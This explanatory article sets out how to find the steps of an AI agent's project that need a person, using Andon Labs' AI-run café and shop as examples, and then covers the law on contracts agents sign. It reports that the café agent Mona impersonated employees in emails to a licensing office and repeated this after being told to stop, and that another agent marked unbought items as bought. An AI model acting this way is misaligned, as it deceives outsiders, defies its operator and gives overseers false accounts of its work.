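# Which steps of a project AI agents cannot complete without a human, and how to find out

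## AI agents, long projects and the parts people play in them

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model and a set of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents now do most of the work in some projects that would once have taken a team a year. But a project can still stall on one small step that the agent does not complete. For example, a landlord may need a signature, a bank may need to see a passport, or an electrician may have to connect an oven. A step that stays incomplete until a person acts, whatever the reason, is a human-dependent step. Anyone who wants to find these steps before a project starts, or to check somebody else's list of them, needs to know roughly how agents work and how the parts of a project depend on one another. It also helps to distinguish the different jobs people do in a project, since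 "human involvement" covers several of them.

### How an agent works

"AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI's focuses on the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A system can meet Anthropic's definition even if it stops ten times a day to ask a person for something.

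The parts of an agent are less disputed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that developers equip with memory, a browser and a computer interface. Engineers use the word "scaffolding" for these tools and the code that connects them to the model. The model produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of it into a click, a search or an email and returns the result to the model. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) treats this cycle as the core of every agent: the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until a stopping condition is met. An agent looking for shop premises might search a property site, discard the listings without a kitchen and write to two landlords. When one of them replies, the model reads the reply in the next round.

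The model retains nothing between runs, so anything the agent will need later has to be in a file, including the plan, the decisions so far and the emails it has sent. Macedo also recommends that the instructions for a long-running agent list the ways a run can end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and out of budget. An agent is blocked when it meets something it cannot get past by itself. Macedo examined fifty published sets of such instructions and found that 74 percent named their end states. With the rest, it is unclear how anyone would tell whether an agent is waiting for a person or has run out of things to try.

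### Steps that wait for other steps

Suppose a business owner asks an AI agent to open a bakery. The project breaks into steps, each with a result that someone can check, such as a signed lease or a bank account that accepts a transfer. On the first day, the agent can compare flour suppliers, draft a menu and build a website, in any order or all at once. Other steps depend on earlier ones. The company must exist before the bank will open an account, and the deposit on the premises has to come out of that account. Nobody can install an oven until there is a lease, and the food inspection can't happen until there is an oven. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a classification that separates sequential tasks, where each step needs the previous result, from parallel tasks and from mixtures of the two. Opening a bakery is a mixture, like most real projects.

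Planners work out the earliest finish of a step from the steps it waits for. If step *i* takes time *d*(*i*), its earliest finish is

*F*(*i*) = *d*(*i*) + the latest *F*(*j*) among the steps *j* that must come first.

For a step that needs a human, *d* includes the time the person takes to act. If an agent fills in the bank's forms in four minutes but the owner's appointment is nine days away, the step still takes nine days. If the owner never goes, *d* is infinite, and so is *F* for every step that depends on this one. The website doesn't depend on the appointment, so it still goes up on day one.

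An agent can do 95% of the work for a bakery that never opens, because opening requires every necessary step to be complete. The percentage usually measures hours or volume of output, not which steps remain. If an agent does 95 of 100 hours of labour and the other five are the final inspection, the bakery may be a day from opening. If those five hours are the owner's dealings with the bank, there is no deposit, lease or oven, and much of the agent's effort has gone into documents that nobody can use yet.

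The same gap appears in software projects, where no landlord is involved. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. After they had written the new code and two reviewing agents had gone over every line, "absolutely none of it worked yet". It took days of further work before the program compiled, started and passed its tests.

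A project can sometimes continue even when an agent cannot complete a step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is researching a report and cannot open an article behind a paywall. The user tells it to skip the article, and the work continues. Similarly, a bakery can open without a loyalty card, but not without premises. For each step an agent cannot complete, one therefore also has to know whether the project has a way around it.

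### Performing, authorising, watching, answering

A person may perform a step, authorise it, watch over it, or answer for it legally. In a small business one person often does all of these, so they are easy to confuse, but they can also be split among four different parties. Say the bakery's agent chooses an oven and prepares the order. The co-owner who controls the company's card approves the payment. The shop manager monitors the agent's activity log and could cancel the order, but sees no reason to. An electrician connects the oven when it arrives. If the bakery then fails to pay the invoice, the seller has a claim against the company, not against the manager or the electrician.

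Taking a person out of one of these jobs does not change the other three. A robot that could install ovens would replace the electrician, but the co-owner would still have to approve the payment. Legal responsibility can also shift while the same people stay involved. The think tank interface cites the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The think tank argues for a similar shift where AI agents leave their users little control.

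Requiring approval does not guarantee that a mistake can be corrected. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which the system's designers decide, from whether the action can be undone, which depends on the action itself. For example, a non-refundable deposit cannot be recovered even if a co-owner approved it.

Not every check needs a person, either. Macedo holds that whoever produces a piece of work should not approve it, and a second agent can satisfy that principle, as the reviewing agents did in the Bun translation. When someone says that a step "needs review", it helps to ask whether a rule requires a human reviewer or whether another agent could do the review.

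### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually use three phrases to describe how closely a person is involved in running an automated system. A person is in the loop when the system cannot continue until they act, on the loop when the system proceeds while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop when they have no chance to step in before the action takes effect. The idea of grading automation is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Finer scales show the gradations between the three categories. In one that VentureBeat quotes, the computer at level 3 narrows the options to a few and leaves the choice to a person, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to.

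The phrases fit single steps better than whole projects. The bakery's owner can be in the loop for the lease, on the loop for flour orders and out of the loop for the wording of the website.

Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles a user can play, from the most involved to the least. They illustrate all five with the same agent and tools, and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

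| User's role | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent acts only on request | The user finds and reads the sources; the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis and delegates the reading |
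| Consultant | The agent plans and leads; the user gives preferences and direction | The user says which literature deserves a closer look and comments on the draft |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | The user supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The user receives a finished report |

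In legal and policy writing, and in ordinary speech, an agent's "operator" is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Feng and colleagues use the word for a user who keeps control of the work and calls on the agent for help. The bakery's owner is the agent's operator in the ordinary sense even if she only reads its logs, but Feng and colleagues would then call her an observer.

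The steps that need a human are easiest to see when the user is an approver, because the agent then turns to the user only for those steps. The approver may have very little to do. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that needs a single approval to earn it, and judge their risks to be similar. An observer cannot help the agent, so an agent built for observers has to find a way around each blocker or fail.

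Two features of the scheme limit its use for finding these steps. First, it describes only the user, but a project must often wait for someone else. The bank clerk who inspects the passport, for example, plays none of the five roles. Second, Feng and colleagues call whoever issues the request the "user", which may be another AI agent, so an approver in their sense is not necessarily a person.

Because the agent's abilities stay fixed across the five roles, Feng and colleagues can treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. The same reasoning separates two causes of a human-dependent step. An agent has an ability limit when it fails the step even with every permission and credential it needs. For example, an agent that acts only through a browser cannot lift an oven. It has a permission limit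 when it could carry out the actions but a law, an institution or its operator requires a person, as when the agent can complete the bank's form but the bank insists on seeing the owner. Either limit can stall a project in the same way, so telling them apart means asking whether the agent could complete the step if it had every permission and credential. Better models and tools can remove an ability limit, while a permission limit stays until someone changes the rule, and whoever made the rule can also tighten it.

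### What agents could do by the end of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not complete multi-day projects on its own. At the time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

The Bun translation came three months later. Between 3 and 14 May, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, an Anthropic employee, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The finished code passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform, but the translation broke 19 things that had worked before. Bun's team has since repaired them all.

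In September, Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reported a project of similar size, which rewrote the software that runs GitHub's coding agent as 800,000 lines of Rust. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (separately submitted batches of changes), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, it cost around $120,000 and took three weeks of Toub's own time, and Toub estimates that such work would once have occupied a whole team for a year or two.

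People did substantial work in both projects. Sumner spent about three hours deciding with Claude how to translate patterns from one language into the other. He then watched the agents for most of the eleven days and changed their instructions when the output looked wrong. At the end, he checked that the tests were really running and merged the new code. GitHub advertised its rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the parts that connect the software to other programs and reviewed the work, although no human read all of the code.

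Rewrites are also unusually well suited to agents. The old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex points out, so tests can show whether the new one behaves correctly, whereas a new product often has nothing comparable to test against. Nearly every step of a rewrite also happens on machines the company controls, under permissions it can grant itself in minutes. The bakery's owner, by contrast, needs things from a landlord, a bank and a food inspector, who are all outside the business.

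## Finding which steps need a person, with an AI-run café as the example

The imaginary bakery has a real counterpart, a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026 with an AI agent as its manager. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives agents real businesses to run and studies the results, set up the café and named the agent Mona. Human baristas brew the coffee and serve the orders, as Brooks (2026) reported in *The barista is human*.

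That description doesn't identify which steps stopped until a person acted. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that reports about the café mean little without a list of the steps humans performed. The commenter argued that the AI would not be managing the café at all if a person had asked a model to write the job advert, posted it, collected the applications and then asked the model which applicant to hire.

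You can draw up such a list by breaking the project into steps with checkable results and recording who completed each one. For each step a person completed, you then ask why it needed a person.

### What to write down

The wording of a result affects what the list can reveal. An agent can complete "ingredients ordered" by ordering anything, while "the kitchen has ingredients it can use" is harder to satisfy and closer to what the café needs. Splitting a broad step also helps when different parties could complete its parts. For example, "barista hired" covers an advert, an interview, a choice between applicants and an employment contract.

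An agent's own notes are weak evidence that a step is complete. Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at Fortune use another of its agents, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and marked some items as bought when it had not bought them. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Checking for receipts would have revealed the missing purchases sooner.

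A person's name on a message doesn't prove that the person wrote it, either. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, from PYMNTS, reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. The company told it to stop, but Mona did it again under a different colleague's name. Anyone compiling the list from the department's inbox would have wrongly credited Mona's work to two people.

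It is also worth recording whether the agent ever attempted the step, because a step the owner completed in advance is no evidence that the agent would have failed. It also matters which model the agent was using and when. By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). A barista at the café said the early Mona had been flexible and slow to push, whereas the new one checked stock down to the box.

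### Six reasons, and how to tell them apart

There are six common reasons why a step takes a person. Three questions separate most of them.

| Why the step takes a person | Would the agent succeed with the owner's credentials? | Would the obstacle also stop a competent stranger without authority? | Would a different provider accept the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the ability | No | No | It would fail there too |
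| The law requires a person | It could carry out the actions, but they might not count | Usually | No, if the same law binds every provider |
| An identity check requires a person | Often | Yes | Perhaps, if its check is lighter |
| The service's own rules bar software | Yes, until the service notices | No | Often |
| The operator chose to keep the step | Yes | Yes | The provider is not the obstacle |
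| The step needs a body | No | No, if the stranger can be there in person | Only if it sends people of its own |

The question about credentials is usually a thought experiment, because giving an agent the owner's bank login may break the bank's terms, and using someone else's identity may be a crime. If a service offers a test version, you can try the step there with a dummy account.

The second question can be answered by imagining a capable person who started work this morning, with the agent's tools and information but no right to sign for the company and no identity document in the owner's name. If they would get stuck where the agent did, the obstacle is authority or identity, and it may not matter that the agent is software. If they would get through, the agent was stopped because it lacks a skill or a body, or because a rule bars software. Imagining the same person at a desk in another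 city then shows whether the step needs a body, because someone who can only type and telephone can't receive a crate of milk.

Comparing providers helps to distinguish a legal requirement from a company's policy. If one supplier insists on speaking to a human and its competitor takes orders from anyone who pays, the first supplier's requirement is a policy, not a law. A requirement set by the operator is the easiest to recognise, because the owner could drop it immediately.

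A missing skill and a missing body are ability limits, and the other four reasons are permission limits. A step can need a person for several reasons. Connecting an oven takes hands and, in many countries, a licensed electrician, so a robot that could do the physical work would still have to wait for the electrician. Asking the questions again as if the first reason were gone can reveal any others.

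### What a wrong answer costs

A missing login can be mistaken for a missing skill. Many services in Sweden, for example, require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individual people. An agent has no BankID of its own, so it stops at the login page. A better model would stop there too, so it would be a mistake to record that the agent "can't handle Swedish permit applications" and wait for a better model.

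Mona successfully applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that does not require BankID, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. An owner who knows the BankID login is the obstacle can look for another route that doesn't require it, or take a minute to log in and leave the form to the agent.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent did poor work because it lacked permission. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. A higher spending limit would not have prevented this and would have allowed larger mistakes.

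It is also easy to mistake an operator's habit for law. An owner who wrongly believes that the bank requires a human to approve every flour order may keep approving them for years. Owners may also drop a check that the law does require, and learn of the mistake when an inspector finds it.

### The café, step by step

Andon Labs signed the lease before Mona had anything to do. The company wrote "We signed a lease" in its account of the café, excerpted by lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The café's website names Vectorview AB as the operating company, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Mona analysed the lease and listed tasks in order of priority, including the food business registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

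Mona then obtained permits and signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). It also negotiated with suppliers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the two people it hired, told Nextgov/FCW that about 30 people had applied and that his interview was a video call with a voice at the other end.

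| Result | Who completed it | Why it took a person |
|---|---|---|
| Signed lease | Andon Labs | The operator kept the step; the tenant must also be a legal person |
| Electricity contract | Mona | No human step reported |
| Food permit | Mona | No human step reported |
| Outdoor seating permit | Mona, on a revised application | No human step reported on the café's side |
| Login to any service that demands BankID | A person with a BankID | Identity check |
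| Supplier accounts and deals | Mona | No human step reported |
| Baristas chosen | Mona | No human step reported |
| Baristas employed | Andon Labs | Law, and the operator's choice to guarantee their pay |
| Ingredients the kitchen can use | Mona, with baristas catching errors | The agent lacks the ability to do it reliably |
| Deliveries taken in | Baristas | Body |
| Coffee made and served | Baristas | Body |
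| Cash register and technical support | An Andon Labs employee | Unclear |

A company signed the café's lease and the AI agent, Mona, signed its electricity contract, although both commitments run for years. Mona never attempted the lease, so we can't tell from this example whether a landlord would have dealt with an agent. The electricity contract shows that a supplier will sometimes accept terms an agent has agreed to, but whom such a contract binds is a legal question.

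The cash register is harder to classify. Nextgov/FCW found that an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the register and the technical side of the café, and rarely needs to come in. She may be repairing hardware, which requires hands, or using an administrator's account that the company has chosen not to give Mona. Asking her what she does on a typical visit would settle it.

Most of the entries that credit Mona rely on Andon Labs's own account, and the company has an interest in the result. According to The Northern Voices, its profile at Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups, describes its mission as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Grzelczak's description of his interview supports the entry for hiring. The permits and contracts have no comparable outside witness, so one can enter only "no human step reported" for them.

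### Eggs, tomatoes and a street Mona had never seen

In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed these purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

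Nobody had to approve these orders, and all of them went through. A step listed as "order placed" would count as one the agent can complete without help, even though the kitchen depended on a barista to notice the problem. It is more accurate to list the step as "ingredients the kitchen can use", where Mona had an ability limit.

But part of the limit may lie outside the model. A competent person working from another city wouldn't know that the kitchen had no stove until someone told them, and a list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented the egg order. Mona also ordered far too much bread on some days. On others it missed the bakery's deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to Qahwa World, an Andon Labs staff member told reporters that Mona forgot earlier orders once they fell outside its limited memory. Better record-keeping might fix that without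 a new model. The suggestion about the oven is harder to blame on missing information, because Mona made it after hearing that there was no stove.

Mona attached a sketch of the street outside the café to its first seating application without ever having seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona could have asked someone in Stockholm for a photograph, as a human manager working remotely would have done, but it lacked the judgement to ask. The step is easy to misclassify as one that needs a body, because somebody has to look at the pavement.

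Mona also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. Nextgov/FCW reports that the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A person has to take in the boxes, but an agent can choose a time when someone will be there. PYMNTS reports that a barista came in on his day off for a 5 a.m. delivery of an emergency order placed after Mona missed a wholesaler's deadline.

### What the café earned

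The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. In that time, one customer paid 9,000 kronor in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. One Hacker News commenter argued that the early sales showed only that Stockholm's technology crowd had come to see a gimmick.

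Later figures partly support that argument. Qahwa World reported that 50 to 80 curious customers came each day in the first weeks. In June, the screen on the café's wall showed that 18,486 kronor was left of the starting 300,000. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by 12 November the café still had not made a profit and that it recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model were at least as high as the café's sales.

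These losses are little help in finding which steps need a person, because a café can lose money even when no step has to wait for a person. They are also weak evidence of a limit on the AI's ability, since many human owners fail too and no human ran a second café on the same street for comparison.

### People who had not agreed to take part

Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thinks it is unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who have not opted in. He points to the police officers who had to deal with the invented sketch and to the suppliers who received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona wanted to undo a mistake. He wants a human operator involved in every outbound action that affects other people.

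Some commenters on Hacker News were less troubled. One replied that suppliers can charge for last-minute changes or drop a bad customer, and that some contractors would welcome the fees. Another thought that small business owners, who have no professionals to handle the bureaucracy, also often need several attempts at a plan. Others answered that police and permit staff can't bill applicants or turn them away. They also saw a new imbalance, because a careless application used to take the sender some effort and an agent can now produce one with almost none.

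Commenters quoted Andon Labs as saying that the café is meant to show publicly what current AI can do and to start the discussion early enough to prepare. That supports running the experiment but doesn't answer the complaint about consent. The complaint seems strongest for the police and the licensing officials, who had no choice about dealing with Mona, and weaker for suppliers, who were at least being paid.

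Willison's rule would also change the table by making permit applications and supplier orders steps that the operator keeps, even though Mona could still send them. Any list that covers only the operator's own staff is incomplete, because the officer who noticed that the sketch was wrong did part of the work of getting the permit, just as the baristas did part of the ordering.

### Andon Market and the employee who was late

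Andon Labs had opened a shop in San Francisco shortly before the café. According to Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired a painter for a mural. By late April it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth, while rent was around $7,500 a month, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). In August the shop had still not made a profit.

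As in Stockholm, Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The company explains that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The employer has to be a company or a person, but Andon Labs was not required to review the agent's decisions about staff. It chose to, and it used that review in August.

Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the handbook and took no action for weeks, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) recounts. People at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, which Andon Labs staff reviewed and carried out.

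Headlines announced that an AI had fired a worker. Broken into steps, the event looks different:

- Noticing that the lateness broke the rules took a human reminder. Luna had access to everything it needed, so this was an ability limit.
- Luna reached the decision, though with help. It first suggested only a formal warning and moved to dismissal after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
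- Ending the employment fell to Andon Labs, which was the legal employer and had also chosen to review such decisions.

Andon Labs later replayed the case with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. The replay is evidence about what those models would decide, but it doesn't show whether they would have raised the matter unprompted, which Luna failed to do. The Star reports that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan reports Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is hard to say whether the ability limit belongs to a current model or an older one.

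### When an agent hires people for physical work

Both agents hired people for work they could not do through an API, an interface through which one program can control another. "There's no API for a coffee maker," Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, joked at Fortune's conference, as Lichtenberg reports. After the first goods arrived in San Francisco, Luna concluded that the shop needed someone there to open it every day. It advertised on Indeed and other job sites, interviewed 20 candidates by phone and made offers to a handful, in some cases after about three minutes. The founders told Good Morning America that they had only watched. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna's hires greeting customers and restocking shelves.

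If an agent can hire someone to do a step that involves physical work, the step still needs a person but no longer has to wait for the owner. An agent with a budget can find the worker, explain the job and check the result, and the owner may never hear about it. When planning a project, it is therefore worth recording whether each step needs the owner or could be done by anyone the agent hires.

Hiring also creates steps that can need a human for different reasons. Somebody has to be the legal employer and answer to the authorities. Swedish labour inspectors looked into the café, and Lichtenberg reports that it passed. Paying can become a human step by accident. Mona asked its baristas to buy supplies on the way to work with their own credit cards. A person had to carry the supplies, but the baristas used their own money only because they had no company card to hand. The operator could fix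 that by issuing one.

Some online marketplaces now cater to agents. On RentAHuman, which launched in early 2026, people list their skills and rates so that agents can book them for errands and other physical tasks. Registrations on such a site show only that people are willing to work for agents. The number of completed, paid tasks is a better measure of how much agents are hiring. The café and the shop are firmer evidence that agents hire people, because named people did the work and both agents found them on ordinary job boards.

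Finding workers takes time, which delays the step. In San Francisco, Andon Labs' own staff worked in the shop until Luna's recruits could start. Without those staff, the goods would have arrived at a locked door there too.

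## Signing contracts and company filings

A contract that an AI agent concludes can be valid, although it binds a person or a company and never the software. Legislators in the United States dealt with this point more than 25 years ago. The electricity contract that Mona signed for the Stockholm café isn't worthless just because software can't be a party to a contract. The legal rule of attribution decides whether an agent's act counts as the act of the person or company it was meant to bind, and sometimes it doesn't.

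### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that American states can adopt. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state has adopted it except New York, which has a similar law of its own. Section 14 covers contracts made by software. Under the Illinois version, *Automated transaction* (Illinois General Assembly, 2021), the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A contract can also form between an electronic agent and a person, for instance when a customer clicks a button knowing that it will make a shop's software complete a sale.

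UETA defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Its drafters had simpler programs in mind, but Proskauer thinks today's AI agents arguably fit the definition. American judges had reached similar results before the statute existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

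UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and it doesn't change the rest of contract law. A contract still needs an offer, an acceptance and terms clear enough to enforce. If an AI agent writes to a mill that the bakery "may want some flour in May", the message doesn't create a contract, and it wouldn't if the owner had written it either.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's act is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain how to decide whether an act is attributable, so judges have to look to ordinary contract law and the law of agency.

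### Who the contract binds

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty, and the principal can sue an agent who breaks that duty. Software can't consent, has no legal duties and has no money to pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that judges often follow, limits the role of agent to persons, including companies. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Restatement therefore treats an AI agent as a tool, like a fax machine, however much judgement it exercises, and its user bears the consequences when it malfunctions.

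For a signing step to succeed, several things have to be true:

1. The AI agent does whatever counts as accepting or signing, such as clicking "I agree".
2. The law attributes that act to a person or a company.
3. That person or company already exists and has the legal capacity to make the contract.
4. They authorised the agent to do this, or led the other side to believe that they had.
5. The law requires nothing more for this type of document, such as a notary.

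An AI agent can usually do the first of these without help. The others can depend on what people did earlier. For example, a signature can look fully automated even though it required permission that the owner gave months before. Anyone who lists the human steps in a project should include that permission.

In law, a human agent can have actual or apparent authority. Authority is actual if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. It is apparent if the other side reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent has authority. Suppose a bakery owner tells a mill that her purchasing manager handles all orders, but privately tells the manager not to spend more than $500. If the manager orders $900 of flour, the order is made without actual authority, but the owner will probably have to pay because the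 mill didn't know about the limit.

The result would probably be the same if an AI agent replaced the manager. A judge could look at the instructions and passwords the owner gave the agent and at what the mill had reason to think, since the judge couldn't ask what the software "reasonably believed". The agent's case might differ from the manager's if the agent itself told the mill that its limit was $5,000. An employee can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, but if an AI agent is only the owner's instrument, its message looks a lot like a message from the owner. An owner who cares about a limit should therefore tell suppliers about it herself or set it on the payment card.

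Nobody can pass on authority they don't have. If a shop manager has no right to commit the company to a lease, she can't give that right to an AI agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but another page of the site contradicted this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The case concerned misleading information, not a contract that the chatbot had made, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, it's hard to see why the same argument would work better for an owner whose AI agent had placed an order.

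A software supplier can legally be an agent, even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege discrimination by Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. A federal judge in California let the case continue in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants across the country to join. The theory concerns discrimination law, but it suggests that an AI agent's supplier might sometimes share responsibility with the business that uses it.

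### When the software makes a mistake

Proskauer imagines several purchases that go wrong. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the AI tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. In another, a user sets a $100 limit for running shoes, and the tool spends £250. In both cases the shop has done nothing wrong, and the user may well have to pay.

Section 10 of UETA gives some protection against errors, but mostly to people dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Such a person can undo a mistaken purchase if the software gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly and she hasn't used the goods. This helps a customer who types 11 instead of 1 in an online shop, but not an owner whose own AI agent types 11. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that side can sometimes escape the consequences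 of an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

Under American contract law, when only one party made a mistake, that party can usually get out of the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Mona's order of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove probably wouldn't meet this test, since an egg supplier has no way of knowing what is in the kitchen. A small café's order for 120,000 eggs might, because its size would give the supplier reason to suspect a mistake.

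It is harder to decide who knew what when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trader's software profited from cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The other traders' side argued that the contracts were based on a mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's highest court looked at what the software's programmer had known, found no sign that he had set out to exploit such a mistake, and let the trades stand.

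That approach suits a program with fixed rules that one person wrote. The developer of an AI model has probably never heard of the bakery, and the bakery's owner can't predict everything the model will do with her instructions. Proskauer finds a similar problem in the official comments on UETA, which state that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The programmer and the user may want different things. For example, a developer could design a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop even when that shop charges the user more.

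The owner generally cannot recover her losses from the developer if the terms of service disclaim the developer's responsibility, unless a court refuses to enforce them. Early consumer products of this kind came with such terms, which also asked the user to cover claims against the developer.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses surprising behaviour more directly. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under it, as under UETA, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on an act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A mill that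 receives an order for 40 tonnes of flour from a corner bakery would therefore be wise to confirm the order before delivering.

### Documents that still need a person

Some documents need more than a click, because the signature has to prove something about a human being.

| Document | Why a person has to act | What an AI agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notarised deed | A notary has to confirm who the signer is and that they are signing willingly | Draft the deed and book the notary |
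| Filing under penalty of perjury | Someone has to affirm that the facts are true and can face prosecution for lying | Fill in the form and check the facts |
| Document with an EU qualified electronic signature | EU law requires the signatory to be a natural person | Prepare the document and send it for signature |
| Contract with someone who insists on a human signer | The other side is free to refuse | Negotiate the terms or look for someone less strict |

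Many American states let people appear before a notary by video, but a person must still appear. When an individual signs a deed in England, a witness must watch, and the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2019 that the witness must be physically present.

Under Delaware law, whoever signs a limited liability company's certificate of formation affirms, under penalty of perjury, that its contents are true to the best of their knowledge. An AI agent can fill in the form, but prosecutors cannot charge it with perjury.

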